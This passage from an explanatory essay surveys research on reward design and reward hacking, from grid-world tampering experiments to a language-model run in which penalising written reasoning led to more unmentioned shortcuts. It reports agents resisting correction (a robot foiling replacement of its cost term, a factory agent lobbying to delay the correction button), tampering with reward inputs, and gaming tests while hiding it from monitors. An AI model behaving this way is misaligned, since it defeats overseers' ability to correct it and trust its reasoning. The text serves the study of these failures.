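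A controller can therefore be fixed without anyone having chosen what it rewards. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but their everyday drives are often stand-ins for it, such as play or exploration. Dupoux and colleagues warn that these internal signals can become mismatched to the environment and lead to addiction or self-harm, and that artificial agents with similar signals could fail in similar ways. Freezing the controller would not help, because its rule would stay the same while the environment changed. They suggest that people may need to audit the controller and be able to intervene in it, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's ban on outside modification.

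### A reward that learns

A fixed rule may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. One alternative is to let people keep correcting the rule. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that the reward function could be a neural network that adapts to its user. For a user who wants to get fit, the agent's reward might combine their heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes how the network combines these measurements.

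Suppose the agent gives too much weight to steps and exhausts its user. With a fixed reward function, it would keep doing so, while with an adaptable one, it could shift some weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can also be viewed as a single overall objective, which the adaptable reward helps to achieve. Their design therefore also has a fixed objective at the top.

| Design | Stays fixed while the agent runs | Can change |
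|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | The terms of the intrinsic cost | Their weights, perception, the world model, the critic |
| Dupoux and colleagues | The controller | What the two learning systems know and pursue |
| Silver and Sutton | The aim of satisfying the user | The reward function |

Byrnes objects that the fitness agent could raise its reward by taking the user's step tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from changing its goal. Feedback might fix the first problem once the user noticed. But an agent whose reward depends on feedback has a reason to influence that feedback.

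In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem mathematically. They imagine a child who learns what to value by asking a parent. The child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", because banking is easy to succeed at, and a reward of 1 if it is "doctor". The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows.

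An agent that maximises the reward it ends up with asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. It accepts the penalty of 1 in order to choose what counts as reward, even though a banker and a doctor would each prefer to avoid that penalty.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it learns. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of guaranteed sacrifice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

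An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To prevent this, the reward function must depend only on facts the agent cannot affect, a stronger condition called uninfluenceability.

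In a simulation of the career example, the agent learned not to ask either parent which career to choose, because the answer would have lowered its expected reward. It could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. Both parents would have said doctor. As long as the agent asked neither, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so taking the money had an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It took the money, which scored −0.1 under the correct reward function. Taking the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

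One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. However, designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking or writing. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This seems to include Silver and Sutton's process, since the user's feedback is meant to keep changing the reward.

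### Why an agent may protect its present reward

Armstrong and colleagues' agent judges a plan by the reward function it will have at the end. An agent that instead judged every plan by its current reward function would have no reason to steer its learning towards an easier goal, but it would have a reason to prevent any change to its goal.

LeCun's planner works in this second way. Suppose that engineers decide the warehouse robot spends too long charging, and plan to replace its hunger term with a weaker one. The robot's world model predicts that, after the replacement, it will let its charge fall to 5 per cent. The present hunger term gives that future a cost of 15 at every step, so a plan that prevents the replacement scores well. The new term would give the same future little or no cost, but the robot chooses its plan using the present term. A robot that plans only three steps ahead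 would never notice the problem, but one that could foresee the engineers' visit might.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this conflict with an agent that runs a car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, for a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, for a reward of 1 each. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars are harmful and press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the button press by lobbying, but it builds one fewer car in each step that it lobbies.

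A step of petrol cars earns 20 and a step of electric cars earns 10, so each step of delay gains 10, while a step spent lobbying loses only 2. The simulated agent obeyed the button once people had pressed it, but whenever it had any power to lobby, it spent some of its time lobbying to postpone the press.

Holtman could remove the incentive by raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to 2, which makes the two situations equally good. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for people to press the button sooner. The balance has to be exact, and designers can't calculate it in advance for a correction they haven't thought of yet. Holtman uses an earlier idea of Armstrong's and has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when people press the button. He proves that a safety layer built on this principle works in a large class of simplified worlds.

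LeCun's rule bans outside changes to the cost module, whether they come from a hacker or from an engineer who has found a fault. The engineer could still switch the robot off and install a new module, if the robot allowed it. Holtman's agents also protect some of their own components from change, but these include key parts of the layer that lets people correct them. A hostile world may still contain forces strong enough to break this layer, and Holtman leaves open how to make an agent fail safely when that happens.

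## Artificial agents that can alter what their reward function reads

LeCun's ban on changes to the cost module would stop an agent from rewriting its reward function, but not from giving that function false information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate forms of reward tampering. Recent experiments show that an agent that can change the input can fail badly even though its reward function stays the same.

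### Changing the rule and changing its input

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both forms with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want it to bring only diamonds to a goal area.

In a grid-world example of reward function tampering, the agent's reward rule has two adjustable numbers, the reward for each diamond in the goal area and the reward for each rock. By mistake, the rule starts with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. But the grid also has a switch for each number, which flips it between −1 and +1. The agent that collects the most reward avoids the user, flips the diamond number to +1 and then gathers both rocks and diamonds.

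In an example of input tampering, the agent has a correct reward rule that it cannot alter. The rule counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the camera's picture by stepping on a certain square. The camera covers four squares, so the agent gets the highest reward by adding four fakes and walking to the goal area.

Some human behaviour is roughly analogous. Everitt and colleagues count brain electrodes and pleasurable drugs as interference with the reward function, and virtual reality as interference with its input.

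One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the raw picture. An agent that remembers taping photographs to its lens has no reason to believe the extra diamonds are real. LeCun's intrinsic cost similarly scores the perception module's estimate of the world. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and it can go wrong when further training changes how the agent encodes them, as with the frozen joy term that came to respond to bright lighting.

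Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives, that is, whether tampering would bring an agent more reward. A real learning algorithm may not find the behaviour that brings the most reward, so it can fail in different ways.

### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer tested this with agents that had artificial needs and a homeostatic reward, meaning that they gained reward when a need was relieved and lost it when a need grew. Designers often assume that this kind of reward is safe because the total an agent can gain is limited, which leaves it little reason to exploit the reward.

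The main task, DoorKey, takes place on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all 640 steps.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little at every step. Picking up an object or opening a door sets the matching need to 0, while seeing a new view lowers that need by 0.1. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Relieving the needs leads the agent towards the key and the door.

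In some runs, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it set all three needs to zero. The agent then received the same reward for the fall in drive as if it had explored, found the key and opened the door. This is input tampering, because the action changes the needs but not the reward formula. It resembles the animal that could stop feeling hungry by lowering its own set point.

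Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near its end. The needs grew by 1/160 or 1/40 at each step, and Metoyer trained agents with and without normalisation, a common adjustment that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

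| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, open a locked door and pick up a ball. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 agents with a button to solve it, but none did.

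Unlike rats with a lever that stimulates their brains, these agents did not press the button compulsively. In DoorKey they chose among their seven actions almost at random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected from random choice. When their needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 per cent of steps, which was enough to keep their needs low throughout the episode.

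### Why the needs can pay no more than 0.75

Let D₀ be the drive at the start of an episode, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Each step pays the old drive minus the new one, so three steps pay

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The middle terms cancel however many steps there are. Drive is never negative, so the total reward cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. An agent that presses the button immediately gets all 0.75. If it then lets its drive grow back to 0.3, it loses 0.3, and a second press only regains that 0.3. The proof still holds with the button, because pressing it only sets the drive to zero.

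Metoyer's agents also discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step, but the limit stays the same. With a discount factor γ, three steps pay

D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

Each term after D₀ takes something away or is zero, so the discounted total cannot exceed 0.75 either.

An agent that fails the task gets no task reward, so it can get at most 0.75 in an episode, whatever it does with the button. If any way of solving the task gives more than 0.75, the best policy must solve the task.

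An agent usually gets far more reward by solving the task. Suppose an agent with slowly growing needs presses the button on its first step and reaches the goal on its twentieth. It gets 0.75 for the press, loses about 0.04 as its needs grow back to at most 0.12 each, and gets 0.97 for reaching the goal, for a total of about 1.68.

If needs grow very fast, walking to the goal could be not worthwhile, so Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the button, every layout had a solution with a discounted return of at least 1.46. In the best solutions Metoyer found, the agent pressed the button once or twice. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7 when replayed on the same layouts.

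On a smaller grid, Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly. This policy pressed the button once or twice and reached the goal within 13 steps. The availability of the button increased its reward by only 0.01 to 0.05.

The agents therefore failed because of how they learned, not because failing earned more reward. In most cases of reward hacking, the exploit earns more reward than the task. Here, an agent would have earned the most by pressing the button briefly and then going to the goal. The comparison is imperfect because Metoyer did the calculations for the 200 layouts after the experiments and assumed an agent that could see the whole grid, while the real agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch.

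### Why the agents may not have learned

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, so it collects most of the available 0.75 before learning anything. Each press gives an immediate reward, whereas the goal rarely gives one, and the frequent small rewards may obscure the rare large one.

Pressing the button also removes the hints. Picking up the key normally gives a reward of 0.25, because it reduces a need from 0.5 to zero. Five steps after a press, a slowly growing need has reached only about 0.03, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.001.

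The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 of their two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success declined. The other 70 apparently reached the goal by luck and learned little from it.

Adding the button made agents with needs do worse than agents without them. With normalisation on, agents with only the task reward and no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Slowly growing needs raised this to 20, but adding the button cut it to 1.

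### Charging for each press

Metoyer next subtracted a cost from the task reward for every press, using slowly growing needs with normalisation on.

| Cost per press | DoorKey runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents learned the task in every run, although more slowly than agents without a button. On the small grid, the best policy no longer presses the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy still presses once at the start, but the PPO agents kept pressing throughout long, unsuccessful episodes.

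The penalty worked partly because pressing the button could not reset it, and partly because the designer knew about the shortcut in advance and could count every use, which will not be true of most shortcuts.

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 agents would solve the task at a cost of 0.1. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses written down before the experiments, including this one.

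Several of the others concerned farming, in which an agent without a button repeatedly picks up and drops the key to relieve the same need. With normalisation on, 9 of 20 DoorKey agents farmed when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming is not worthwhile, because the other two needs keep growing meanwhile. Metoyer suspected that agents got stuck in the habit before they had found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training did not help. Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor. Some agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them had stopped by the end.

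The experiments cover two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep trying different actions, which could matter a great deal because the agents that failed were still acting almost at random after two million steps. The button was also always within reach, and pressing it usually carried no penalty, so tampering was easier than it would be for most real machines.

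### Rewards found by search

Metoyer designed these needs by hand. Biological drives evolved over many generations, and Dupoux and colleagues propose to develop their fixed controller in a similar way, over simulated lifetimes. Such a process might produce needs that are harder to exploit.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried a small version of this. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Every need had its own weight, amount of relief and growth rate, so 12 numbers defined a candidate. Two search methods each tried 120 candidates, one learning from earlier candidates and the other picking at random. Both favoured candidates that helped agents learn DoorKey and a second task, UnlockPickup. The search and the checks on its best candidates took 1,560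 training runs.

The reward that Metoyer selected from the adaptive search also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used. Agents with this reward succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes on average over training, compared with 0.4 per cent for agents with only the task reward. But only 4 of 20 agents with the selected reward had solved the task by the end of training. All 20 agents with Metoyer's hand-designed needs, which responded specifically to the key and the locked door, had solved it.

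The search did not protect against the reset button. When Metoyer added one to DoorKey, average success over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, and the number of runs solved fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 29 per cent. Metoyer had predicted the drop before running the test, because the selected reward function would reward a reset and no candidate had been tested with a button during the search.

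Metoyer recommends that the worlds used for the search include foreseeable exploits. Dupoux and colleagues' simulated lifetimes would need the same precaution, and would still offer little protection against unforeseen shortcuts. The experiment tested only one selected reward against the button, in one task, so other searches might do better by chance.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice problems. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers.

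The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during the run, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

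This was a single small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

The penalty's rule need not have changed for this to happen. Its input was reasoning that the model itself wrote, so training could reduce the penalty by making the model take fewer shortcuts or mention them less. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever wording avoids a penalty. As with the fake diamonds, the input became a worse guide to what the designers cared about.

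The grid-world agents changed the input to their reward function with a separate button, which an engineer could remove or penalize them for using. The language model changed its input through the ordinary writing it needed to do its work.

The reward probably also contributed to the problem in Google's run. In DoorKey, solving the task earned more reward than anything an agent could do with the button, but PPO failed to learn to solve it. In Google's run, the model would have been penalised for a shortcut it discussed openly but not for one it left unmentioned. It therefore seems to have learned the behaviour that earned more reward, so a better learning algorithm might have made the problem worse.

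Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A penalty could instead be based on the finished solutions, where Google found signs of the unmentioned shortcuts. That would remove the direct pressure on the reasoning, but the model also writes the solutions and could learn to take shortcuts that the penalty misses.
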